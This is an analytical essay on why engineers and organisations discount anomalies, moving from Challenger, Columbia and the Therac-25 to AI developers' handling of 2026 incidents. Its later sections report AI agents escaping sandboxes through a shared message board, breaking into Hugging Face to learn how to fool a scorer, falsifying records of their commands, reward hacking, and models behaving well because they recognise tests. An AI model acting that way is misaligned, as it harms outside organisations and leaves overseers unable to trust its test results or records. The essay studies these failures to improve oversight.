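Suppose an agent misbehaves in one run per 100. Its developer retrains it and thinks there is an even chance that this has removed the fault. If the fault were still there, 300 new runs would all be clean only 5 per cent of the time, so after 300 clean runs she can be about 95 per cent confident that the fault is gone. But suppose the agent recognises nine tests in ten as tests and always behaves well in those. Only 30 of the runs could have revealed the fault, and all 30 would be clean 74 per cent of the time even if it remained. Her confidence should rise only from 50 to about 57 per cent.

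In AISI's simulated scenarios, Anthropic's newer models rarely or never tried to deliver malicious code. Opus 5.5 never did, and Mythos 5.1 did in only 0.3 per cent of runs. But the newer models suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that AISI was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of the test.

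A model may also behave well because it lacks the opportunity or skill to misbehave. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code either, but it mainly cited practical obstacles rather than the harm the code would cause. A more capable model with the same inclinations might have overcome those obstacles.

Bad behaviour is also harder to interpret when a model thinks its surroundings are simulated. GPT-6 Astra said in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behaviour in such cases as important evidence of misalignment. When Mythos 5 attacked a real person, it had also called its target simulated.

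Retraining can also remove a symptom without removing its cause. Suppose an agent writes "I'll use the stolen password" before breaking into an account, and its developer penalises such remarks until they disappear. The agent may have stopped using stolen passwords, or it may only have stopped mentioning them. To find out which, the developer has to check whether the agent still uses them, and must not train the agent on that check.

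## Why engineers and organisations discount anomalies

The OPERA physicists could spend months tracing their anomaly to a loose cable because nothing urgent depended on the answer. Engineers often find an anomaly when a deadline is close and the system has worked so far. The best-documented example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after take-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its boosters, and engineers had been finding damage in these joints for more than four years.

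### The eroding seals

Morton Thiokol built each booster from stacked steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, with the second ring as a backup for the first. The designers packed putty into the joint to keep burning gas away from the rings, and they expected the gas would never touch them.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the problem with the booster joint back to a 1977 pressure test. Thiokol had calculated that the metal parts of the joint would press together under pressure, but they bent apart, which could leave a gap that the sealing rings might not fill. Thiokol's engineers didn't expect this to cause serious problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, thought leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He drafted two memos for his branch chief to sign,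 and in the first he warned of "catastrophic failure". The commission found no reply to either memo.

After the space shuttle's second flight, in 1981, engineers found damage to an O-ring, a seal in one of the booster rockets. By 1985 such damage was common, but NASA and Thiokol, the boosters' manufacturer, always found a reason to keep flying.

| Flight | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches, about a fifth of its thickness | The reviews for the next flight did not mention it |
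| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated erosion had sealed in the laboratory |
| January 1985 | Soot got past the primary rings, and heat reached a secondary ring for the first time | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A primary ring where the nozzle joins the booster never sealed and eroded by 0.171 inches, and its backup eroded too | Marshall blamed the leak test, and its booster manager imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every later flight |

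The erosion in April 1985 was almost twice the calculated maximum. Managers replied that the calculation applied only to rings that sealed. They thought this one never had, and that a leak test at higher pressure would catch any others like it. That may have explained the damage to the nozzle joint, but Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, pointed out that the failure of the calculation for one kind of joint should have made them doubt the similar calculation for the other.

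The leak test caused some of the damage. It forced air through the joint, which could blow holes in the putty that later let jets of hot gas reach the rings. As NASA raised the test pressure in the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 and then to 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12 to 56 and then to 88 per cent. The engineers knew about this side effect but accepted it because they wanted to be sure the rings could seal.

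Managers also kept relying on a backup that NASA had officially ruled out. In December 1982 Marshall reclassified the joint between segments as having no dependable backup, because the second ring might lose contact when the metal bent. More than two years later, senior reviewers still accepted the damage, partly because of "redundancy".

Doubts tended to disappear as information moved up the hierarchy. After the flight in January 1985, the coldest so far, Thiokol suggested that cold made leaks more likely. Marshall's 18-page briefing included this warning, but the single page that reached NASA's top-level review left it out. In July the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his vice-president that a similar failure in a joint between segments could kill the crew. Thiokol set up a team to fix the joints, but its members complained of constant delays. In December, with no fix ready, one of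 them asked for NASA's tracking system to list the problem as closed, and he later told the commission that he did so "because I was asked to do it."

### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch the next morning. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold rubber would spring back too slowly to fill the gap. In their bench tests, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal as the metal moved away. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

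The Presidential Commission pieced together that evening's teleconference from testimony. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching if the rings were colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled, but added that he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight, after 24 flights without one. He added that the rule might delay the launch until April.

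Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior manager then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and Thiokol recommended launching. The officials who made the final launch decision never heard about the dispute.

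Lund later explained that Thiokol normally had to show Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly. That night, he and his colleagues were trying to prove that the boosters would fail, and they couldn't. Under that standard, even a one in three chance of killing the crew would not have justified stopping the launch.

The managers also misread the record on temperature. Someone on the call pointed out that a flight at 75°F had leaked soot too, which seemed to show that cold was not the cause. Seven earlier flights had come back with damage in the joints between segments, at joint temperatures of 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. Those temperatures alone show no obvious pattern, but the undamaged flights had all launched at 66°F or above. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the nineteen warmer flights that were inspected. (The boosters from one other warm flight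 sank before anyone could inspect them.) If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones was only about 1 in 250.

However, these counts leave out the nozzle joints. With those included, ten of the nineteen warmer flights that engineers could inspect had damage, and the chance that all four cold flights would have damage by luck alone rises to about one in nine. Boisjoly had good reason to focus on the joints between segments, because their backup seals were less dependable. Still, the pattern depended on knowing which joints to count. Even the full record couldn't show what would happen at 31°F, the estimated joint temperature at Challenger's launch, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight.

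### Past success as a safety margin

The physicist Richard Feynman wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, that people at NASA gave enormously different estimates of how likely a disaster was.

| What might fail | Who made the estimate | Chance of failure per flight |
|---|---|---|
| The whole shuttle | Working engineers | About 1 in 100 |
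| The whole shuttle | NASA managers | About 1 in 100,000 |
| The main engines | An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| The main engines | Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| The main engines | Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| The main engines | NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 |

By the managers' estimate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. But 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that careful selection and inspection might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. The engineers also disagreed among themselves. Rocketdyne's estimate of the failure rate for its own engines was less than a thirtieth of Marshall's.

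The shuttle's 24 safe flights could not show whether the risk per flight was 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, the managers' figure. At 1 in 100, there was a 79 per cent chance of 24 safe flights in a row. At 1 in 100,000, they were almost certain. The record therefore favoured the managers' figure by a factor of only about 1.3. By the rule of three, it showed only that the risk was probably below 1 in 8.

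Officials used the damaged seals as evidence of safety, when the damage should have made everyone less confident. In tests, a seal failed only when engineers cut into it by a full radius. Gas had eroded the seals in flight by only a third of that, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman thought this misused the term. A bridge with a safety factor of three is designed to carry three times the expected load without damage. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing.

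A margin of this kind is meaningful only if engineers know what determines the damage. Thiokol predicted erosion with a formula fitted to scattered measurements. Some measurements were twice as high as the fitted curve, so erosion twice as deep as predicted would have been unsurprising. The strength of the gas jet also depended on unpredictable holes in the putty. Without a better explanation of the erosion, engineers could not rule out three times as much damage on the next flight as on the last.

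The 24 safe flights were also a poor guide to Challenger's last one, because NASA had never launched a shuttle in such cold weather.

### Whether the managers knowingly gambled

In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Diane Vaughan found that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules and sincerely believed that the joints were an acceptable risk. She rejected the common explanation that they knew the seals might fail and gambled with the astronauts' lives to keep to the schedule. *Power to Explore*, NASA's own history of the Marshall center, is more cautious than that explanation in summarising the commission's view, which was that the managers knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous.

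Her account of the normalization of deviance describes a sequence that repeated itself as the damage recurred:

1. Engineers found a sign of danger, such as an eroded ring.
2. They officially acknowledged that the risk might be greater than they had thought.
3. They reviewed the evidence and ran tests or calculations.
4. They officially accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew and came back safely.

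After each round, the accepted damage became part of the standard for judging the next flight. The question shifted from why gas was reaching the rings at all to whether the latest damage was worse than before. Mulloy told the commission that the launch constraint required him to check whether new damage fell within the "experience base". Under that test, damage that had once been alarming could count as reassuring.

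Vaughan also explained why the warnings looked less serious at the time. Some were mixed, because undamaged flights followed damaged ones. Others were weak. For example, Thiokol said the cold before the January 1985 flight was the worst temperature change in Florida's history, so it seemed unlikely to happen again soon. Once erosion became frequent, people saw it as routine. Schedules and budgets also mattered in her account, but mainly because they had shaped what everyone regarded as normal work.

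There is evidence for both views. Mulloy imposed the launch constraint himself and ordered a review of every case of erosion, which someone hiding a known danger would be unlikely to do. The official who approved flying without a dependable backup said the boosters had been among the least worrying parts of the program. But somebody at Marshall wanted an unsolved problem recorded as closed, and the night before the launch, Thiokol's managers overruled engineers who had plainly stated their fears. Feynman thought NASA's leaders might have exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to protect their funding, or might have believed their own figures.

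Both explanations can be partly right, because people can avoid finding out something that would force them to stop. If the managers gambled, more scrupulous people in their place might have prevented the accident, but on Vaughan's account, scrupulous people who followed the rules could have made the same decision.

### Foam strikes on Columbia

NASA lost a second shuttle in a similar way. Foam insulation covered the shuttle's fuel tank, and the design rules required that no foam come off and hit the vehicle. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later found that foam had come off in 65 of the 79 flights with usable pictures. The shuttles kept landing safely, and NASA came to treat the dents from the foam as a matter for maintenance crews.

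In October 2002 a large piece of foam broke off near the front of a shuttle's fuel tank and dented part of a booster. NASA cleared the next shuttle to fly before anyone had solved the problem. On 16 January 2003 a piece from the same place hit Columbia's left wing about 82 seconds after launch. While the crew was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing, but managers did not pursue the requests. Columbia broke up as it returned on 1 February, killing its seven astronauts. When investigators fired a similar piece of foam at a wing panel that summer, it made a hole about 16 inches (40 centimetres) across.

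According to the board, the engineers again had to prove that the situation was unsafe. They had little chance of doing so because the managers hadn't obtained the pictures that could have shown the damage.

By the time of the Columbia accident in 2003, NASA had studied the Challenger accident for years and reorganised its safety offices, and Vaughan's book had been available for seven years. Knowing about normalization of deviance evidently did not protect NASA from it. Barkett and colleagues concede that people in AI are more aware of such risks, but that awareness may not protect them either.

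### The Therac-25 overdoses

NASA's managers saw the damage and judged it acceptable. The makers of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, instead kept attributing reports of harm to other causes. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) bases its account on court papers and regulators' files.

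The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had used software to replace some of the mechanical locks and separate circuits that prevented overdoses in older models. AECL's safety analysis left out programming errors, on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong beam energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

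The first known victim, in Georgia, told the technician that the machine had burned her, and the technician replied that this was impossible. When the hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the beam could have failed to spread out properly, its engineers told him that it could not.

After a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine overdosed a patient in Ontario in July 1985, its manufacturer, AECL, suspected a faulty switch. AECL couldn't reproduce the fault, but it changed the switch mechanism and claimed that this made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. In February 1986 it told a hospital in Washington State that the machine couldn't have caused a patient's injury and that no similar incidents had occurred. It gave a hospital in Texas much the same answer in March, and suggested that the building might have an electrical problem. The Texas hospital found no electrical problem and started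 using its machine again on 7 April, and the machine overdosed another patient four days later.

The hospital's physicist and the machine's operator then worked out how to reproduce the failure. If the operator typed in a treatment and corrected it quickly enough, the machine could end up with the wrong settings. This was a systematic fault that only unusual conditions triggered. Slow, careful tests would never have found it, and an operator became more likely to trigger it as she got faster at her job. The older Therac-20 had a related fault, but its mechanical locks had prevented injuries, so nobody had noticed. Fixing the fault didn't end the accidents, because a different programming error caused another overdose in Washington State in January 1987.

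AECL's safety analysis helps explain its replies. To someone who believes a machine has a 1 in 100 billion chance of choosing the wrong energy, almost any other explanation for a burn seems more likely, including a bad switch or faulty wiring. AECL's figure made no allowance for the possibility that the analysis was wrong, a flaw it shared with the calculations that Ord and colleagues criticised. AECL also considered each report largely in isolation. The switch was a plausible explanation for one overdose, but much less plausible after similar reports from other hospitals.

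Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that no official body investigated these accidents, so little is known about how AECL developed its software or what its engineers said to one another. The letters show that AECL gave wrong explanations, but not whether its staff believed them.

### Experiments on near misses

Accident reports can't show whether a lucky escape by itself makes people bolder, because many other things could have influenced their decisions. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* that when chance helps avert a failure, managers count the event as a success and so feel safer afterwards.

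With their colleague Peter Madsen, they described two of their experiments in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2011. In one, business students, NASA staff and space contractors judged a fictional manager who had skipped a safety investigation and an outside review because he was short of time. Each participant read one of three versions of the story, which differed only in the outcome. In the first, his spacecraft worked. In the second, the flaw he had missed caused a problem, but the spacecraft still sent back its data because the sun happened to be in a favourable position. In the third, the sun was in an unfavourable position and the mission failed. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the trouble-free success.

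In the other experiment, participants controlled a rover on Mars. They learned that there was a 95 per cent chance of a severe sandstorm and a 40 per cent risk that driving through it would wreck the wheels. Half of them also read that the rover had driven through sandstorms before without harm. About three-quarters of this group chose to drive on, compared with 13 per cent of the others. In the 2008 paper's second experiment, Dillon and Tinsley also gave both groups the same failure data and only one group a paragraph about near misses.

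It can be reasonable to lower a risk estimate after a lucky escape. Suppose an engineer thinks a storm is equally likely to have a 40 per cent or a 4 per cent chance of wrecking the rover. If the rover survives three storms, she should become about 80 per cent confident in the lower figure. But participants in both groups said the risk was still 40 per cent, and those who knew about the earlier storms were more comfortable with that risk.

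In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people relaxed when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, but took more precautions when they saw it as one that almost happened. Their scenarios included an approaching hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a storm. A homeowner whose house has come through three hurricanes undamaged may conclude that it is safe, but she is more likely to buy insurance if the last one dropped a tree on her neighbour's car. NASA's reviews mostly described the seals reassuringly, stressing how much of each ring was left.

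These participants made quick decisions about imaginary rovers and storms, and a wrong choice had no consequences for them. An engineer who has worked on a booster for ten years knows much more and has more to lose, but she also has deadlines to meet and a manager to answer to. The experiments show that a lucky escape can make people more willing to take a risk, but not how strong this effect is inside a company.

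### The problem of hindsight

The Challenger, Columbia and Therac-25 accidents are famous because people died. Investigators worked back from each disaster to the related warning and found that somebody had explained that warning away. If an organisation dismisses 1,000 anomalies and one of them leads to a disaster, investigators will study that one in detail. They have no reason to open the files on the other 999, which might contain the same reasoning.

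By the time of the Columbia accident, NASA's list of critical shuttle parts contained 4,222 items in the most dangerous categories, where a failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. In 1985, the booster seals were one worry among many, and the danger was less obvious than it looks now.

Knowing an outcome also makes it seem more predictable. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about an obscure nineteenth-century war. Those who were told how it ended thought that outcome had been more likely than those who were not told did, even when asked to ignore what they knew.

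Engineers' warnings from before the accidents partly answer this objection. Ray and Boisjoly named the right joint and explained how it might fail, so investigators did not invent the warning afterwards. But other engineers may have written equally urgent memos about parts that never failed. To know how much attention such a memo deserved, someone would have to collect them all and count how many were right.

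Bad reasoning is easier to identify without relying on the outcome. Leaving the undamaged flights out of a comparison would have been a mistake even if Challenger had landed safely. Claiming a safety factor from damage that the design didn't allow was also a mistake whatever happened later, as was telling a hospital that there had been no other incidents when there had.

Feynman also examined parts of the shuttle that had not failed. He found the same gradual loosening of standards in the main engines, which worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight. NASA's original rule, for example, limited an engine to half the running time that two sample engines had completed without failing. After engineers found cracks in some turbine blades, NASA let blades run for as long as the earliest cracked ones had, with no margin. The FAA counted a crack as a failure, but NASA then argued that only a completely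 broken blade was one, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

Feynman found that NASA discounted anomalies in some departments but not in others. A separate team tested the shuttle's flight software as a suspicious customer would, and treated each of the roughly six errors it found as serious, even though none had done any harm. This difference between departments makes it less likely that the habit is an illusion of hindsight, or that it is inevitable. But Feynman chose NASA because it had just lost a shuttle, and he examined only a few of its systems.

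The experiments on near misses avoid the problem altogether, because the researchers chose at random who would read about a near miss. Airlines provide evidence from real organisations, and most of their flights end safely. In a 2016 paper, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley analysed American airlines' records from 1990 to 2007. They found that airlines became safer after accidents and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without clear signs of danger. This supports a narrower claim than the famous accidents suggest, since organisations can learn from a near miss when the danger is obvious enough.

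None of this evidence shows how often a dismissed anomaly leads to disaster. The rate may be very low, in which case engineers who dismiss anomalies are usually right, as Yudkowsky and Soares grant. Their argument depends only on the weaker claim that people discount anomalies without first finding out which ones are harmless. But if the rate is that low, most delays to fix anomalies would not prevent a disaster. If NASA had grounded the shuttle until it had redesigned every part with a waiver, the shuttle might never have flown.

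## How AI developers have treated their own anomalies

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI had several chances to stop the AI agents that eventually broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI staff noticed some of the agents' misbehaviour weeks before the break-in. OpenAI described what they saw and did in a technical report that August, so outsiders can follow its handling of these anomalies almost day by day.

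### The signals before the break-in

OpenAI's agents worked in sandboxes, many without direct internet access, and fetched the software they needed from an internal server. On 12 May an agent that lacked a data file for its task left a note on this server asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents soon found such notes and added their own, and the server became an unofficial message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. By 26 May some agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet.

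| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | How they explained it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | OpenAI's report gives no explanation | OpenAI's report mentions no response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected something scanning the research network, and responders traced it to agents using the message board | The activity came from a test of hacking ability | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
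| 4–6 July | The server went down, and responders found that someone had gained an administrator's control over it | The server had a security flaw | They rebuilt the server, cancelled the agents' credentials and told the software's maker about the flaw |
| 7 July | The rebuilt server was working | Apparently, the repairs had solved the problem | They resumed the hacking tests |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems | OpenAI's own data might have been exposed | They contacted Hugging Face as a customer |
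| 19–20 July | A tool detected unusual account activity, and responders then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI's agents had probably carried out the break-in | They stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI didn't notice the break-in while it was happening and took another week to discover that its agents were responsible.

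OpenAI's report doesn't explain why the on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June. One likely reason is that the agents were supposed to be hacking. In the test, ExploitGym, agents are told to attack pieces of software, so network scanning would have looked less alarming than in a spreadsheet exercise. But knowing which test an alarm came from doesn't establish that the test is under control. The responders had also found that agents were exchanging messages and using the server to move around the network, which the test did not require.

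In July, staff took the problem much more seriously. They found a real fault and repaired it within two days, but the agents still had the same reasons to look for a way out. Just after midnight on 8 July, the day after the tests resumed, an agent reached the internet again. By that afternoon the agents had built a new message board.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the first message board when they made the July repairs. Yet one team had seen it in May, and responders had found it again on 27 June. If the leaders had known, they might have asked not only how one agent had taken over the server, but also why so many agents were working together to get out.

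The delay also gave the fault time to grow, because OpenAI was still training some of its models and the training sometimes rewarded the behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs, it found that unauthorised messages had stayed about equally common throughout, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, had risen sharply. During the weeks when the first message board was in use, OpenAI trained the agents that built the second.

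OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, says more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Nobody has published a list of the other alerts OpenAI's staff handled that spring, so outsiders can't tell how much the one on 27 June stood out. The responders' handling of what they already knew is easier to fault. They had found agents breaking out of their isolation from each other, but this finding did not reach the people who decided a week later that testing could resume.

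### What outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited two staff members from METR, which tests what AI agents can do, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such agents under control. They spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the second board in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

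According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Many people had assumed that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their tasks, but they had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of finding each other. They believed that the scorer would also check whether they had found the answers by the permitted method, but OpenAI hadn't included this check.

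The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR studied, an agent made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. All the cases METR found were small trials. The agents were trying to deceive the scorer, not people, but a human investigator would have to rely on the same records.

OpenAI's report says that the agents were looking for solutions online, and calls this reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the developer didn't intend. METR's findings also fit that definition, but they describe something worse than copying answers. Copying an answer spoils one test result, but an agent that learns to deceive its examiner could make every later result unreliable, including those a developer uses to decide whether its model is safe.

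METR's investigation had important limits:

- OpenAI restricted it to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later.
- The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the company's own investigation were out of scope.
- The investigators couldn't run the internal research model that did most of the hacking.
- They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but couldn't rule them out.
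- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, nothing removed was important to its conclusions.

METR also admits that it made some editing decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators in future, though it stands by its conclusions. Its report is still strong evidence of what the agents did, but it contains hardly any evidence about why OpenAI's staff let them continue. For that, outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's own account and on journalists' sources. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's account includes none of its employees' reasoning.

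### Whether the incident was an outlier

OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that kept trying for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goals. If the combination was rare, the incident is weak evidence of how the company's agents will usually behave.

OpenAI's own figures make the combination look less rare. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and 198 of them (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the test. If it launched 20,000 and divided the tasks evenly among them, about 4,400 agents got one of the unsolved tasks. OpenAI had deliberately trained the research model to be persistent, and agents had been leaving each other messages since May.

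The unsolved tasks also made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This pattern fits a systematic fault that appears under particular conditions. Agents rarely misbehaved when they could solve their tasks, but many looked for a way to cheat when they could not. A developer that ran the same models on easier tasks might see almost no misbehaviour and wrongly conclude that the models were safe.

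OpenAI argues more convincingly that its customers use models with more safeguards. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software supplied with its products reduced attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But the company removes some safeguards to measure how well a model can hack, and it will need to keep doing this as models improve. The conditions that led to the break-in are therefore likely to recur inside the company, even if customers rarely encounter them.

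Other organisations have traced incidents to faulty tests. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, had run on 15 systems. In AISI's incident the same month, some agents' instructions accidentally made their exercise look impossible.

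When three organisations make similar mistakes within a few months, it is no longer reasonable to treat faulty tests as rare accidents, even though each mistake could be a one-off and each organisation can correct its own. AECL's engineers made a similar error when they looked for a separate explanation for each Therac-25 overdose. Developers will keep making mistakes in their tests, so they need models that don't attack strangers when a test goes wrong, or sandboxes that contain the models when they try.

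Anthropic's first breach was disclosed three months after it happened. Perhaps nobody noticed the breach in April, in which case Anthropic needed better monitoring. But if somebody noticed it and thought it unimportant, better monitoring wouldn't have helped.

### When the numbers looked good

In a much less dangerous case, OpenAI overruled an anomaly without explaining it. In April 2025 the company prepared an update to GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users talked to. Before the release, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company's standard tests looked good, and the users who tried the update in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI released it on 25 April.

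The new version was sycophantic, flattering users, agreeing with them too readily and praising bad ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after releasing it. The company said in a published explanation that it had gone ahead because of the favourable results, and that this had been the wrong decision.

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at the time, so good results on its standard tests were almost no evidence against the testers' worry. The user trial was worse than uninformative, because people often enjoy flattery and a sycophantic model might well score higher than an honest one.

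The testers reported only a vague feeling, and a company that delayed every release because someone felt uneasy would release very little. OpenAI could have asked them for examples, spent a few days turning those into a test, and compared the new version with the old one. It chose to release the update and learn from the result. The risk was tolerable because the update affected a chatbot's manners and the company could restore the old version within days.

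### Whether companies dismiss every incident

In *Can we just pull the plug?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that AI companies have explained away the warnings they have had so far. They write that companies that saw AIs planning to steal their own weights found reasons to dismiss each incident, such as that the AI was too incompetent to succeed or that it had misbehaved only because the test was contrived.

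Both excuses may be true, and a developer would be foolish to ignore them, because a plan that can't work is less urgent than one that can. They become a problem when the developer stops investigating because of them, since incompetence is temporary in a technology that improves every few months. A company that dismisses a plan as incompetent should be able to say how competent a plan would have to be to change its mind.

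Researchers could test the broader claim on a list of incidents that wasn't compiled by working back from a disaster. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, contains 44 incidents involving AI agents. For each one, they could record the company's explanation, whether anyone checked it, and whether the behaviour came back. The count alone doesn't show that companies dismissed any of the incidents, and the list can't include anomalies that nobody noticed or reported.

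OpenAI appears to have a longer list. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), California's attorney general says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents by mid-November, and adds that 80 losses of control were not necessarily 80 successful attacks. OpenAI must have recorded these incidents at some point to count them, but it may have found many of them only when it searched old transcripts after July. If so, it hadn't dismissed those incidents when they happened, because it hadn't noticed them.

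The strongest evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's claim would be a company that gave up something valuable because of an anomaly that had done little harm. The summer and autumn of 2026 provide several candidates:

- In July OpenAI disabled ExploitGym, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack, along with models derived from it.
- In August, Axios reported, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.
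- Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.
- On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. Within days it had also paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools.
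- In late September OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

The first of these is weak evidence, because almost any company would stop using a model that had just attacked another company. The last two are much better evidence. Contacting a chatbot is much less serious than breaking into 41 servers, and GPT-6.1 Astra failed in internal tests before customers could use it. A company that always dismissed incidents would have dismissed these.

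However, all these decisions came after the break-in at Hugging Face had become a public scandal, with state attorneys general demanding documents, so we can't tell from them what OpenAI would have done without the scandal. American airlines also learned from near misses only when the danger was obvious, and OpenAI let its agents carry on in May and June, before it was. The pauses didn't stop OpenAI's business for long either. It began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about six weeks after discovering the attack.

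OpenAI seems to have become faster at responding. In the summer, a team first saw forbidden internet access around 26 May, and responders began to stop the tests on 19 July, about 54 days later. In September, according to California's complaint, OpenAI detected the agent's escape within minutes, though the run continued for another two hours before anyone stopped it. The agents at Hugging Face, however, had gone from running commands on one server to controlling several groups of machines in under 13 hours, and more capable agents might do the same in less than two.

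The evidence suggests that before July 2026, OpenAI tended to accept the first explanation for an anomaly that let most of its work continue, without checking whether it was sufficient. Since then, it has sometimes stopped work before accepting an explanation. This is a narrower claim than Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that companies dismiss each incident, which is no longer true, if it ever was.

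### Four mechanisms that might be at work

Barkett and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't require bad faith. They derive four mechanisms from the Challenger disaster, Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and think the same mechanisms are at work in AI companies. The Hugging Face incident supports some of these better than others.

| Mechanism | What it means | Evidence from OpenAI in 2026 |
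|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Deadlines and competition make safety work look like an obstacle | Fairly strong, but partly from anonymous sources |
| False assurance from past success | People take the absence of disaster as proof of safety | Weak |
| Structural secrecy | Warnings get lost between departments and levels of management | Strong |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Outside inspectors come to depend on the company they inspect | Mixed |

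Evidence of production pressure comes mainly from a *New York Times* report. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces its opening. According to the report, two employees emailed senior executives months before the attack to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The newspaper saw messages from this exchange, and the employees told it that no new security measures followed.

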